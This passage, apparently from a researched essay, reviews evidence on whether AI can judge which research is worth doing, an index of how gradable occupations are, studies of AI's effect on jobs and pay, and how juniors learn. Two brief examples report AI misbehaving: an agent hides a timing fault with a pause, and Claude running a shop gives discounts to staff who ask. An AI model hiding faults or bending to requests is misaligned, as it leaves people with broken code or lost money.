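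The agents had a large advantage because their reported method was the best of roughly 150 they had tried and scored, while the people submitted ideas and could not revise them. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Their other experiment is more informative. They started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so expert guidance on where to begin had no measurable benefit.

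People had already made the most important choices, though, by deciding which faults to work on and which benchmarks would count as evidence of improvement. The choice of benchmarks mattered a lot because when the agents trained against only one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Anthropic also cautions that such tests only approximate how a model misbehaves in the real world, and that its researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

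### Choosing a question and choosing a method

The models lost when they had to match experts' opinions and won when a computer measured the result. But the tests also differed in what the models had to choose. Baig and colleagues asked them to compare whole projects, including whether the problem was worth solving, while Jaffe and Sherburn gave them a problem. Either difference could explain the results.

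Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of American politics, each with an important question and a research design that could answer it. Graders, some of them PhD candidates and others AI models, compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question would teach us more.

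Models released before 2026 nearly always produced worse designs than Snyder's, and GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time. Since January, almost all the leading models have produced better designs than his, but graders still found most of the models' questions less valuable. The same people and models judged the designs and the questions, so the scoring method can't explain the difference. AI can therefore outperform a person on work judged by opinion, at least when the judging is about method.

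Snyder wrote some of those papers decades ago, so the models had the benefit of techniques that became common later. The result for questions is also uncertain, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question means much in their field, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. The second explanation fits poorly because the graders didn't know who had asked each question. If the verdicts had been purely random, the models' questions would have won about half the time, so some graders must have shared a standard, though possibly only the AI graders did.

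*IdeaTaste* (2026) found evidence for the opposite view. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that four research communities published in 2026. The models proposed the same topics and general methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete plans. When experts rated proposals without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals trailed the human ones most on likelihood of success. The AI ideas that matched no human paper did worst, so the models probably hadn't found good opportunities that people had overlooked.

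| Test | What the model chose | How researchers scored it | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | The better of two proposals | Agreement with experts | People |
| Hall and Myers, questions | A research question | Graders' opinion | People, mostly |
| Hall and Myers, designs | A way to answer it | Graders' opinion | AI, since January 2026 |
| *IdeaTaste* | A whole research plan | Later papers and expert review | People |
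| Jaffe and Sherburn | The next experiment | Measured results | AI |
| Chen and colleagues | A training method | Measured results | AI, with many more tries |

The models' performance depended mostly on feedback. They did best when they could try something, see a score and try again. They also did well on political science designs, which had no score, though textbooks set out fairly clearly what makes such a design convincing. They did worst when they had to commit to a plan without trying it and there was no clear standard for judging it. Similarly, in *rTaste* (2026), agents that read a new paper could propose worthwhile small experiments, but there was no evidence that the one they picked was better than the first one they had written down.

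People seem to be better than AI at choosing questions, but the evidence is limited. Nobody has yet funded one set of projects chosen by people and another chosen by AI, then compared the results. All the studies in which people did better measured the choices against other people's opinions or papers that people later wrote.

### Learning taste from citations

Researchers have tried to derive the missing score from citations, as a record of what scientists found useful. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 720,341 pairs of papers from a set of 2.1 million. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. They trained a model to predict which one from the titles and abstracts, using the same algorithm as DeepSeek-R1 and a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

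Training raised a medium-sized open model's accuracy on 1,000 new pairs of papers from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The trained model did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. A version trained only on computer science papers also got better at judging mathematics and physics papers, which suggests that it learned something more general than the fashions of one field.

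Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge as the reward for a second model, which proposed research ideas. Three other AI models chose its ideas over those of the untrained version about 81% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so they may only have sounded like papers that get cited. The study shows that a model can learn what a field is likely to value, but because no researchers took the prediction test, it doesn't show that the model predicts this better than people in the field do.

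Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper's problem was worth choosing. Suppose paper A gets 50 citations in its first year, and its yearly count halves after that. Paper B gets 5 in its first year, and its yearly count grows by 20%. After three years, A leads by about 88 total citations to 18, but B overtakes it in the ninth year. A model trained on the citation counts of recent papers would learn to rank A higher. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that influential work can start slowly, and that citations carry biases their controls can't remove.

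*TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, and argues that this is a decent sign of how much a paper helped other researchers because it favours practical improvements that others can reuse. But a paper that persuades people to abandon a bad line of research might save more time and get fewer citations. Citations also give no information about questions that nobody chose to study.

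Publication records might work where citations don't. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) found that leading models judged social science papers at close to chance and put too many of them in the middle of the scale. It proposes training models on records of which journals published which papers. But journals' decisions depend on the same kind of reviewers who disagreed at NeurIPS. Averaging over thousands of decisions removes much of the noise in the reviewers' judgments, but not the preferences they share.

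### Forecasting and dividing a budget

Dividing money well takes both prediction and judgement, and AI has caught up with the best people at prediction. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the September Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and AI. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from a lead of 20 points in spring 2025.

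These questions have clear answers that arrive within months, so developers can score them far more easily than a five-year profit forecast. But a small difference in forecasting skill often makes little difference to how much value a budget produces. Suppose the fund has 100 hours to divide between researching two companies. The first has a 60% chance of leading to a good investment and the second a 30% chance. Assume the value of the work on each company is its chance multiplied by the square root of the hours, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The best split is 80 hours to 20. A manager who thought the chances were 50% and 40% would split the time 61 to 39, and the fund would lose only about 2% of the value.

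Misunderstanding what the fund wants can do more harm. If the partners think a success at the second company is worth twice as much, perhaps because it would bring in new clients, the right split is 50 to 50. A manager who forecast perfectly but didn't know this would choose 80 to 20 and lose about 5% of the possible value. When the fund can back only one company, a small forecasting error can matter much more, because it may lead the manager to choose the wrong one.

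Experienced venture capitalists make predictable mistakes when choosing which firms to fund. Victor Lyonnet and Léa Stern (2022), in *Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI*, trained an algorithm on French government data about new firms. Investors backed some firms that the algorithm predicted would do badly and passed over others that it predicted would do well. They relied too much on traits typical of the most successful founders, such as being male, highly educated and based in Paris. The data included many firms without venture backing, so Lyonnet and Stern could see how well many of the rejected firms had done, although funding would also have changed their results.

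Language models have done well on a similar test. *VCBench* (2025) gave nine of them founders' profiles, anonymised so that the models couldn't recognise famous names. DeepSeek-V3 picked successful founders more than six times as often as chance would, compared with about 2.9 times for leading venture firms. But a model in a test can choose any founder on the list, while an investor has to find founders and persuade them to take her money.

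Running a business involves many such decisions in a row. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on managing a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and then rarely recovered. When Claude ran a real shop in Anthropic's office later that year, it sold some items below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. These models are now long out of date, but the simulation still matters because developers can use the final bank balance as a score for training newer ones.

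### A skill that employers pay for

People also differ a lot in how well they allocate resources. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2023), in *Economic Decision-Making Skill Predicts Income in Two Countries*, measured this skill with a game in which workers in the United States and Denmark acted as managers and assigned imaginary workers to tasks. People who did better in the game earned more, even compared with others of similar education, IQ and skill with numbers.

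A small version of the game shows why it is harder than it looks. Ana produces 10 units an hour at analysis and 9 at client calls. Ben produces 8 at analysis and 3 at calls. The best assignment puts Ana on calls and Ben on analysis, for a total of 17 units an hour. The obvious choice, putting Ana on analysis because she is best at it, leaves Ben on calls and gives a total of 13. With ten workers and ten tasks, there are about 3.6 million possible assignments, and a player has to consider many numbers at once.

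Software has solved this kind of problem since the 1950s, and an ordinary laptop can now solve the ten-worker version almost instantly. Yet employers still pay more to people who are good at it, probably because real managers don't have the table of numbers. A manager has to estimate how good Ana is at client calls from a few conversations and last year's results, and Ana may soon improve. A model that reads every call transcript could estimate many of those numbers, and the forecasting results suggest it would do so well. The manager would still have to decide whether a client call and a page of analysis should count equally, whereas the game's rules already count them equally.

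## Does grading predict which occupations AI affects?

If AI learns graded work first, workers in occupations that consist mostly of graded tasks should by now use AI more than other workers do, and firms may be hiring fewer of them. Testing this requires a measure of how gradable each occupation is. The best attempt so far is the Reinforcement Learning (RL) Feasibility Index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink.

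### Scoring one task by hand

The index first gives a score of zero to the roughly 44% of tasks that need a human body. For each remaining task, Google's AI model Gemini 3.8 Flash identifies the main output and the most likely obstacle to training, and writes two or three sentences on each of the eight dimensions before scoring it.

The table gives the average score for the roughly 10,000 tasks that pass the gate. The last column gives a hand score, on the same rubric, for the fund analyst's choice of which firms to study next quarter.

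| Dimension | What a 10 means | Average digital task | Choosing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can settle whether the result is right | 5.2 | 2 |
| Simulation | Developers can copy the setting cheaply in software | 5.6 | 4 |
| Information | Everything relevant exists in digital form | 5.8 | 5 |
| Variety | Every instance looks the same | 4.4 | 3 |
| Depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 | 4 |
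| Feedback | A useful signal follows every step | 5.9 | 2 |
| Tool access | Software can do it through text or code alone | 6.6 | 8 |
| Output | A grader can judge the finished product by itself | 6.6 | 6 |
| Average | | 5.7 | 4.25 |
| Index, 0 to 100 | | 52 | 36 |

Choosing firms gets a 2 for verification because colleagues disagree about which choices were good, and a 2 for feedback because results come late and depend partly on luck. The formula gives (4.25 − 1) / 9 × 100, or 36. Nearly half of the points above the minimum come from the last two dimensions, which mostly reflect that she works on a computer and hands over a list. On verification alone, the task would score 11.

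An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance to the job on a scale of 1 to 5. If the analyst's job consisted only of reconciling accounts (score 75, importance 4) and choosing firms (score 36, importance 5), it would score (4 × 75 + 5 × 36) / 9, or about 53. The weights hardly matter, since weighted and unweighted scores have a correlation of 0.9995.

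### Clerks at the top, executives lower down

Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Tax preparers score 71 and travel agents 72, although booking websites had shrunk the travel trade long before language models. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero. Computer and mathematical occupations score highest among large groups, at 56, just ahead of office support at 53, while construction averages 8.

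High pay doesn't go with low scores. The lowest-paid tenth of workers averages 34, the eighth tenth 43 and the best-paid tenth 39. Seniority gives a similar inverted U:

| Level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Entry-level | 37.0 |
| Mid-level | 42.9 |
| Executive | 34.2 |

The low score for executives is consistent with Phil Chen's view of which work is hard to grade. It isn't independent evidence for that view, because the rubric the model used lowers scores for contested judgements and slow feedback. The seniority figures are based on the occupation listed on each person's online profile. A trainee accountant and a partner get the same score if both count as accountants, so the index can't show whether the partner's work is harder to grade.

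A more basic weakness is that AI models produced all the scores. The three models agreed on the ranking but not on the level. GLM-5.3 gave an average of 33, while the other two gave 29. The prompt also tells the model to count methods that developers could plausibly have within five years, including rubrics and AI judges. So the index partly assumes that people who think almost any task can be graded are right. A memo-writing task can score well even if training on its rubric would teach a model to write the long, useless memo B.

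The appendices let readers examine verification separately. Half of all digital tasks score between 3 and 7 on it. It correlates with six of the index's other components at 0.68 to 0.92, but hardly at all with tool access (0.03). The index therefore mixes how gradable a task is with how easily software can operate the tools for it. A test of the claim about grading should drop tool access, or at least enter it separately.

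### Older indices and actual use

Before this index, most researchers used one that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering its quality, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The index measures what AI could do in 2023 and doesn't measure whether anyone can score the result.

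The two indices have a correlation of 0.91 across all 894 occupations. Much of that agreement comes from physical work such as dishwashing, which both indices score low. Among tasks that pass the gate, the correlation falls to 0.38, and it is −0.10 when the older index is the version scored by people. People and models can also score the same occupation very differently. On the older index, human raters gave medical transcriptionists 0.23 and GPT-4 gave them 0.87.

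The most informative occupations are those the indices rank differently. Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists rank high on the older index and low on the new one, because success in their work is disputed, hard to simulate or partly physical. Power plant operators, railroad conductors and air traffic controllers rank low on the older index and high on the new one, because they write little but can see from instruments almost at once whether a decision worked. If grading matters more than text, AI should affect control room jobs before executive ones.

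So far, most of the visible use of AI is in offices. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite two studies, one of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and one of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and both found that people mainly use these tools for information work. But chatbot logs would not include an automatic controller in a power station, and safety rules slow automation there however gradable the work is.

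People have also begun handing whole jobs to agents. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) estimated agent adoption by occupation from the files people use to configure agents on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It compared these estimates with the older automation scores that gave accountants a 94% chance of losing their jobs to computers, and found a coefficient of only 0.33. Management analysts and natural sciences managers had low automation scores but high agent adoption. Their work includes a lot that nobody can grade, yet people still delegate it. However, the people who configure agents on GitHub are unusually technical and may not resemble most managers.

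### What has happened to jobs

The earliest clear effect on demand appeared in freelance work, where clients buy one task at a time. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied about 1.4 million posts on a freelancing platform and found that posts for writing and coding fell 21% relative to posts for manual work after ChatGPT came out. Chatbots learned to write mostly by imitation, so grading doesn't explain why demand for writers fell.

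The most detailed American evidence on ordinary employment comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month until June 2026 and sorted occupations into five equal groups by the Eloundou index. After November 2022, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so they found no widespread loss of jobs.

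Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

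Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Some people hand Claude a whole task, which counts as automation, while others work through the task with it. Young people's employment was about 10% lower in occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common. Working through tasks with Claude was not linked to lower employment among young people, and was linked to slightly higher employment among people over 40.

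This is the closest the payroll data come to measuring grading, but it is only a loose proxy. People probably hand over a whole task more readily when they can check the result quickly, but they do that checking when the work is delivered, and Claude's records don't show how well a developer could have scored the task in training.

Another of their tests is closer to Chen's remark that schools teach what machines are about to do well. They rated occupations by how much the work depends on codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from books. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that relied more on it, but the link was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation.

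Adjusting for education also weakens the main result. Before any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for education cuts that to 9 points, while adjusting for interest rates leaves it unchanged and adjusting for remote work barely changes it. Either AI is replacing what graduates learn, which would make the education adjustment a mistake, or something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, has hurt young graduates.

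Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. But the boom had unwound by late 2022 and the decline went on for more than three years, so a simple return to normal is an unlikely explanation. I trust the direction of the gap more than its size. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero.

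### Studies that find little

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. By 2024 chatbots had changed neither pay nor hours by more than about 1%. Their data end before agents could do long jobs, so the result is weaker evidence about 2026 than about 2024. More recent American studies also find little effect. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in October the Yale Budget Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment.

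The evidence on recent graduates is mixed. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found that their unemployment did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026, when many were looking for a first job, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. But the Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and earned 13% less.

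Both can be true because a finance graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but she does lower the average earnings of finance graduates. The Census Bureau attributes part of the fall in earnings to such moves.

The evidence on pay is harder to interpret. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations using Claude's records. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower in heavily exposed occupations after 2023. Service workers had by far the largest fall, while top earners had none. This pattern is strange for a tool used mostly in offices and conflicts with the payroll data, so something other than AI may have held those wages down.

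A general slowdown in hiring could also hurt young workers, even without AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year. Such a market is hardest on people looking for their first job. Occupations exposed to AI tend to require degrees and hire people at 22 or later, so they could look worse for that reason alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap also appears in occupations that don't require a degree.

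All of these studies measured exposure or use, not how gradable the work was, so even the strongest result can't show that grading was the cause.

### Software engineering as the test case

Tests can score code automatically, so grading should have its largest effect in software. If grading led directly to job losses, software engineers would be losing jobs faster than anyone else.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve study which found that coding employment was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that rate held from ChatGPT's release until mid-2026, there would be about 10% fewer coding jobs than there would have been without AI. The study can't count self-employed people, so the real shortfall may be smaller. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Labor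 Statistics projects 7% growth in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with just under 4% for all occupations.

Several companies have blamed AI for dismissing engineers, but Narayanan and Kapoor found other causes in each case they examined. The payments company Block, for example, cut 4,000 jobs in February after it had more than tripled its staff in the pandemic and come under financial pressure. Since March 2025, New York has asked firms announcing mass layoffs to tick a box if technology was a reason. By late May 2026 only one firm had ticked it, for 46 workers out of about 25,000. Firms may have reasons to leave the box empty, but they also have reasons to blame AI. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasizing AI because it sounds better than financial trouble.

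Narayanan and Kapoor explain the pattern by dividing software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something a team can take responsibility for. AI has greatly reduced the work of building. A study of 100,000 developers found that agents increased the lines of code developers wrote eightfold but increased finished releases by only 30%. Amdahl's law gives about the same increase in releases if writing code was 26% of the work and became eight times as fast: 1 / (0.74 + 0.26 / 8) is about 1.3. The comparison is rough, since writing eight times as many lines isn't the same as coding eight times as fast, but 26% is within the range of earlier studies, which found that developers spend 9% to 61% of their time coding.

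The split also shows up between occupations. American statistics have long counted programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's plan, separately from software engineers, who also decide what the software should do. Programming has been shrinking for years and pays much less. This fits the argument about grading, since programming is the narrower and more gradable job. But the decline began long before AI could write code, so grading by machine can't be its original cause.

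The essay gives much better evidence that AI hasn't replaced software engineers than that it won't. It argues that the work surrounding coding will remain substantial however good AI becomes, because engineers will take on harder decisions as AI handles the easy ones, and because society can insist on human responsibility. Demand for cheaper software may well grow too. But the essay also relies on AI being too unreliable to ship important code unsupervised, which is true as of mid-2026 but may not stay true.

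For now, the software case suggests that grading predicts where AI takes over tasks much better than it predicts where people lose jobs. But software is a single occupation, and it is unusual in several other ways.

### Separating grading from everything that comes with it

Gradable occupations differ from others in many ways besides gradability. Their work is digital and often consists of text, which language models had learned from long before anyone scored the models' answers. Many of their workers are graduates who can work from home. Programmers were also among the first to use AI, partly because the people building it are programmers and made tools for themselves.

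These features overlap so much that an ordinary comparison of occupations can't separate their effects. The two indices have a correlation of 0.91, so a regression containing both would have margins of error about 2.4 times as wide as if they were unrelated. Making up for that would take about six times as many occupations, more than the United States has. Among digital tasks only, the correlation is 0.38, which widens the margins by just 8%. Excluding physical work therefore removes most of the problem, but it also excludes many occupations' main tasks.

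*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to this kind of test. It scored 19,265 task descriptions for how far each consists of execution, meaning carrying work out, and separately for whether AI can do it. The two scores were only moderately related among cognitive occupations, so researchers can separate them. From 2022 to 2025, occupations heavy in execution shrank faster in sectors where more firms had used AI in 2017. But the pattern disappeared when the study weighted AI adoption by employment, and the study couldn't separate AI from other software. Execution is also not quite the same as work that can be graded, since laying out a brochure is execution but no program can grade whether the brochure is attractive.

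A better study would use timing. AI's skill with text spread from November 2022, while large-scale training on scores became common only around the start of 2025. Freelance platforms suit the test because clients buy tasks separately. Take two kinds of writing, online adverts and wedding speeches. An advertiser can count sales within hours, while only the couple and their guests can judge a speech. Both are short, digital texts, sold on one platform at the same interest rates. Suppose the number of posts went as follows, with invented figures:

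| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Speeches | 100 | 80 | 70 |

Adverts and speeches both fall by 20% before 2025, which AI's general skill with text could explain. After that, adverts fall by another 37.5% and speeches by 12.5%. The 25-point difference would be the estimated effect of grading, provided nothing else affected the two differently.

The two could easily differ for other reasons. Developers may have trained their models harder on adverts because advertisers pay more, or cheaper adverts may have led firms to order more of them, which would hide the effect. The study would therefore need many such pairs, including some from coding, such as speeding up a slow query and sketching the design of a new system. People who don't know the employment figures should score at least a sample of the tasks, so that the measure doesn't depend only on AI models.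 The study should also follow pairs in which an automatic check became available on a known date, because a task that became gradable in 2025 would have the same workers and clients before and after.

An experiment could avoid some of these problems. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) described a need for extra capacity to firms, randomly varied how complex the work was, and asked how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Researchers could keep the complexity fixed and randomly vary whether a program can check the result, which would isolate the effect of being able to check work at delivery. However, this would measure what managers say they would do, and it couldn't show whether AI had become better at the task through practice.

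## Do the people left with ungraded work gain, and how will newcomers learn it?

A worker who keeps her job while AI takes over its gradable tasks may earn more, because she spends her time on work that fewer people can do. Computers took over many tasks in American jobs between the late 1970s and 2018, which allows a long test of this idea. Autor and Thompson measured how pay and employment changed in the occupations that lost those tasks.

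### Measuring expertise by the words in a job description

They needed to score the expertise in thousands of tasks without consulting a specialist in each, so they used the rarity of the words used to describe them. Professions coin words for ideas they discuss more often than outsiders do. Economists say "elasticity" to each other but explain the idea to a stranger in ordinary words. The US government writes its job descriptions mainly for job-seekers and their advisers, so a specialised word such as "conduit" probably appears only where plain words would take much longer.

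A word's commonness score is 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4), where U is its frequency in school and college reading, reduced if the word appears in only a few subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" roughly 1,000 times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtracted these scores from 100, so higher numbers meant more expertise, and adjusted them using a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. A task's expertise is the average for its words, and an occupation's is the average for its tasks. In 2018, occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 36% more, or about 19% more than occupations with the same share of graduates.

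To find which tasks had disappeared, Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using software that matches sentences by meaning. File clerks, for example, no longer operated a keypunch. The tasks they lost made up 13% of the job and scored −1.55 for expertise, against a job average of 0.22. Losing them raised the average by 0.13 × (0.22 + 1.55), or about 0.23. But the new tasks, such as typing file numbers into a computer, scored even lower and reduced the average by 0.28, so the job required about as much expertise as before.

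Across 303 occupations, a change in expertise had opposite effects on pay and employment:

| Change in an occupation over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | About 2% higher | About 5% lower |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | About 3% higher | About 14% higher |

These figures are relative to other occupations. In the first row, the people left in the occupation earn more on average, but there are fewer of them, and their combined pay falls by about 3%. Pay rose in occupations that lost their simpler tasks and fell in those that lost their harder ones. Two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, and routine tasks were the simpler part of the work in some occupations and the harder part in others.

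The link between changes in expertise and pay growth is real but weak. Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remain after allowing for the broad type of job and the number of tasks. Autor and Thompson also couldn't tell how much of the rise in pay went to people who stayed and how much came from less expert workers leaving. The measure works worst for managers, whose job descriptions use everyday phrases such as "prepare plans" and "improve efficiency". Among managers and executives, higher measured expertise goes with lower pay. The historical evidence is therefore weakest for the people who choose problems and allocate resources.

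### Winners and losers in the same job

An occupation's average pay can rise while many of the people in it lose. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, projected how language models would affect individual workers. They sorted about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET into 38 kinds and estimated people's skill at each kind from the pay and job changes of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, researchers can infer how well she codes from her pay as an engineer, and then how well she writes from her pay as an economist.

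In their main scenario, machines completely take over processing and analyzing records. This work, which includes tasks like reconciling accounts, is near the graded end of the range. People who did it then have more time for their other tasks, which helps some and hurts others.

Suppose a clerk's job is half records and half dealing with clients, and pay is the square root of the product of the clerk's scores for the two skills. Once the records work is automated, pay depends only on skill with clients. The example ignores anything that changes pay for the whole occupation.

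| Person | Records skill | Client skill | Hourly pay before | Hourly pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 10 | $20 | $14, in another job |
| Bea | 16 | 25 | $20 | $25 |
| Cal | 9 | 25 | $17, in another job | $25 |

Ann has lost her advantage, so she leaves for the best job she can find. Bea gains, and Cal gains most, because poor record-keeping no longer keeps him out. The occupation's average pay rises from $20 to $25, although the two people who were in it at the start now earn $19.50 on average.

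Freund and Mann's projections follow the same pattern. Average pay rises most in the most exposed occupations, but the pay of people who started in them falls. Specialists in processing information leave office jobs and take large pay losses, while colleagues who are better at serving customers and coordinating people stay and gain. That work is generally harder to grade than processing records, so the projections support the hopeful view for people who are already good at it.

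Nobody has yet observed these changes in real pay. The model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so Bea and Cal keep their $25 however many people like Cal arrive. It also lets workers change occupation freely, and only 18% of them stay in the same occupation in any year, compared with 63% in the survey. People in Ann's position may find it harder to leave than the model assumes, and could lose more.

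*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* finds similar evidence in data from firms between 2010 and 2023. Demand for workers fell as AI could do more of their tasks on average. But for the same average, demand was higher when exposure was uneven across tasks, because workers shifted their effort to the tasks AI couldn't do. For example, if AI can do half of every task in one job, and half of the tasks entirely but none of the rest in another, only the second worker can shift her time to tasks that AI can't do at all. By that logic, a job that combines fully gradable tasks with ungradable ones may be safer than a job in which everything is partly gradable. Most of the study period came before language models, and all of it came before agents could do long jobs.

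### Who gains from working with AI

Studies of people using AI at work have reached different conclusions about whether it helps beginners or experts more, partly because they covered different kinds of AI. In Garicano's summary, the studies of taxi drivers and customer-support staff found gains for beginners, and in both cases the AI advised while a person did the job. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a basic AI that works alone has the opposite effect, so we can infer little about agents from these gains.

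People also differ in how well they know their own limits. In a 2024 experiment, *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues found that AI improved performance more for people with low ability. But among people of equal ability, those who were calibrated, meaning they judged their own skill accurately, gained more. The researchers estimated that AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers almost twice as much if everyone were calibrated.

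To see why, suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and each person relies on either the AI or herself, whichever she thinks is more accurate.

| Her real accuracy | What she thinks it is | What she does | Her accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Follows the AI | 80% |
| 60% | 85% | Ignores the AI | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | Follows the AI | 80% |

The first person gains 20 points, the second gains nothing and the third loses 10. In practice, following bad advice seems to be common. Osmani cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants, who accepted wrong answers from an AI nearly 80% of the time. Their accuracy fell about 15 points below what people managed without AI, yet their confidence rose.

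People learn how far to trust their own judgment by finding out when they were wrong. An analyst quickly learns how good she is at reconciling accounts, but she may never learn how good she is at choosing companies. That leaves her little basis for deciding when to overrule an AI that suggests different companies, so she may not gain from the AI even if she is good at choosing them.

### What junior work used to teach

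Junior lawyers learn to recognize dangerous clauses by reviewing contracts. If AI does the reviewing, the firm still gets its contracts reviewed, but junior lawyers don't learn from the work.

Osmani applies this argument to programming in "Earning taste and judgment". He credits almost all his taste to writing standard code and fixing bugs thousands of times, not to talent. Agents now do that work, so juniors have to acquire taste deliberately. He borrows an example from Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft, in which a program has a fault that appears only when two of its parts finish in the wrong order. An agent adds a short pause, which hides the fault most of the time. A senior programmer recognises the problem, but a junior who skips the review releases the code, and it later crashes the site. Osmani also cites a warning from Anthropic that supervising an agent takes the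 skills that people lose when they rely on agents too much.

Others have described the same route to seniority in other professions. Hurst (2026) and his co-authors note that lawyers advise clients only after years of reviewing contracts, and that data scientists learn when to distrust data by working with a lot of it. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports interviews with software engineers. One senior engineer recalled willingly taking on menial work, after which colleagues trusted him with harder things. Juniors said that using AI at university was already holding back the skills that seniors expected them to bring. General skills may matter as much as technical ones. The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* describes research in which specialised skills earned a premium almost only for workers with a strong base in skills such as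 communication and critical thinking.

These accounts show that experts did a lot of graded work before they became experts, but not that they needed all of it. People who became senior are also a biased sample, since others may have done the same menial work for years and learned little. Firms gave juniors contracts to review mainly because the contracts needed reviewing, so it would be surprising if this were the best way to learn.

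### Who pays for the training

Menial work also gave firms a reason to train slow, expensive beginners, who did useful work while they learned. *Training in the Age of AI* models this bargain and finds that it depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number, e (about 2.72), careers are sure to remain at least as profitable as they were before AI.

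Suppose a trained analyst produces work worth $300 an hour and AI produces work worth $60. A novice who barely beats the AI also produces about $60, so the ratio of the analyst's output to the novice's is 5 and the bargain holds. If AI improves to $150 and the analyst doesn't improve, the ratio falls to 2 and the guarantee disappears, though some careers may still pay. If AI also raises the analyst's output to $450, the ratio is back up to 3. Whether firms keep training people therefore depends on whether AI raises experts' output at least roughly as fast as it catches up with beginners.

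Training can get worse even if every beginner still finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each novice works for one expert and picks up that expert's skill, which nobody can write down. Machines do some of the routine work and novices do the rest. Suppose there are eight novices and four experts with skills of 10, 6, 4 and 3, each working expert's output equals her skill, and automation halves the number of novices an expert needs.

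| | Before | After |
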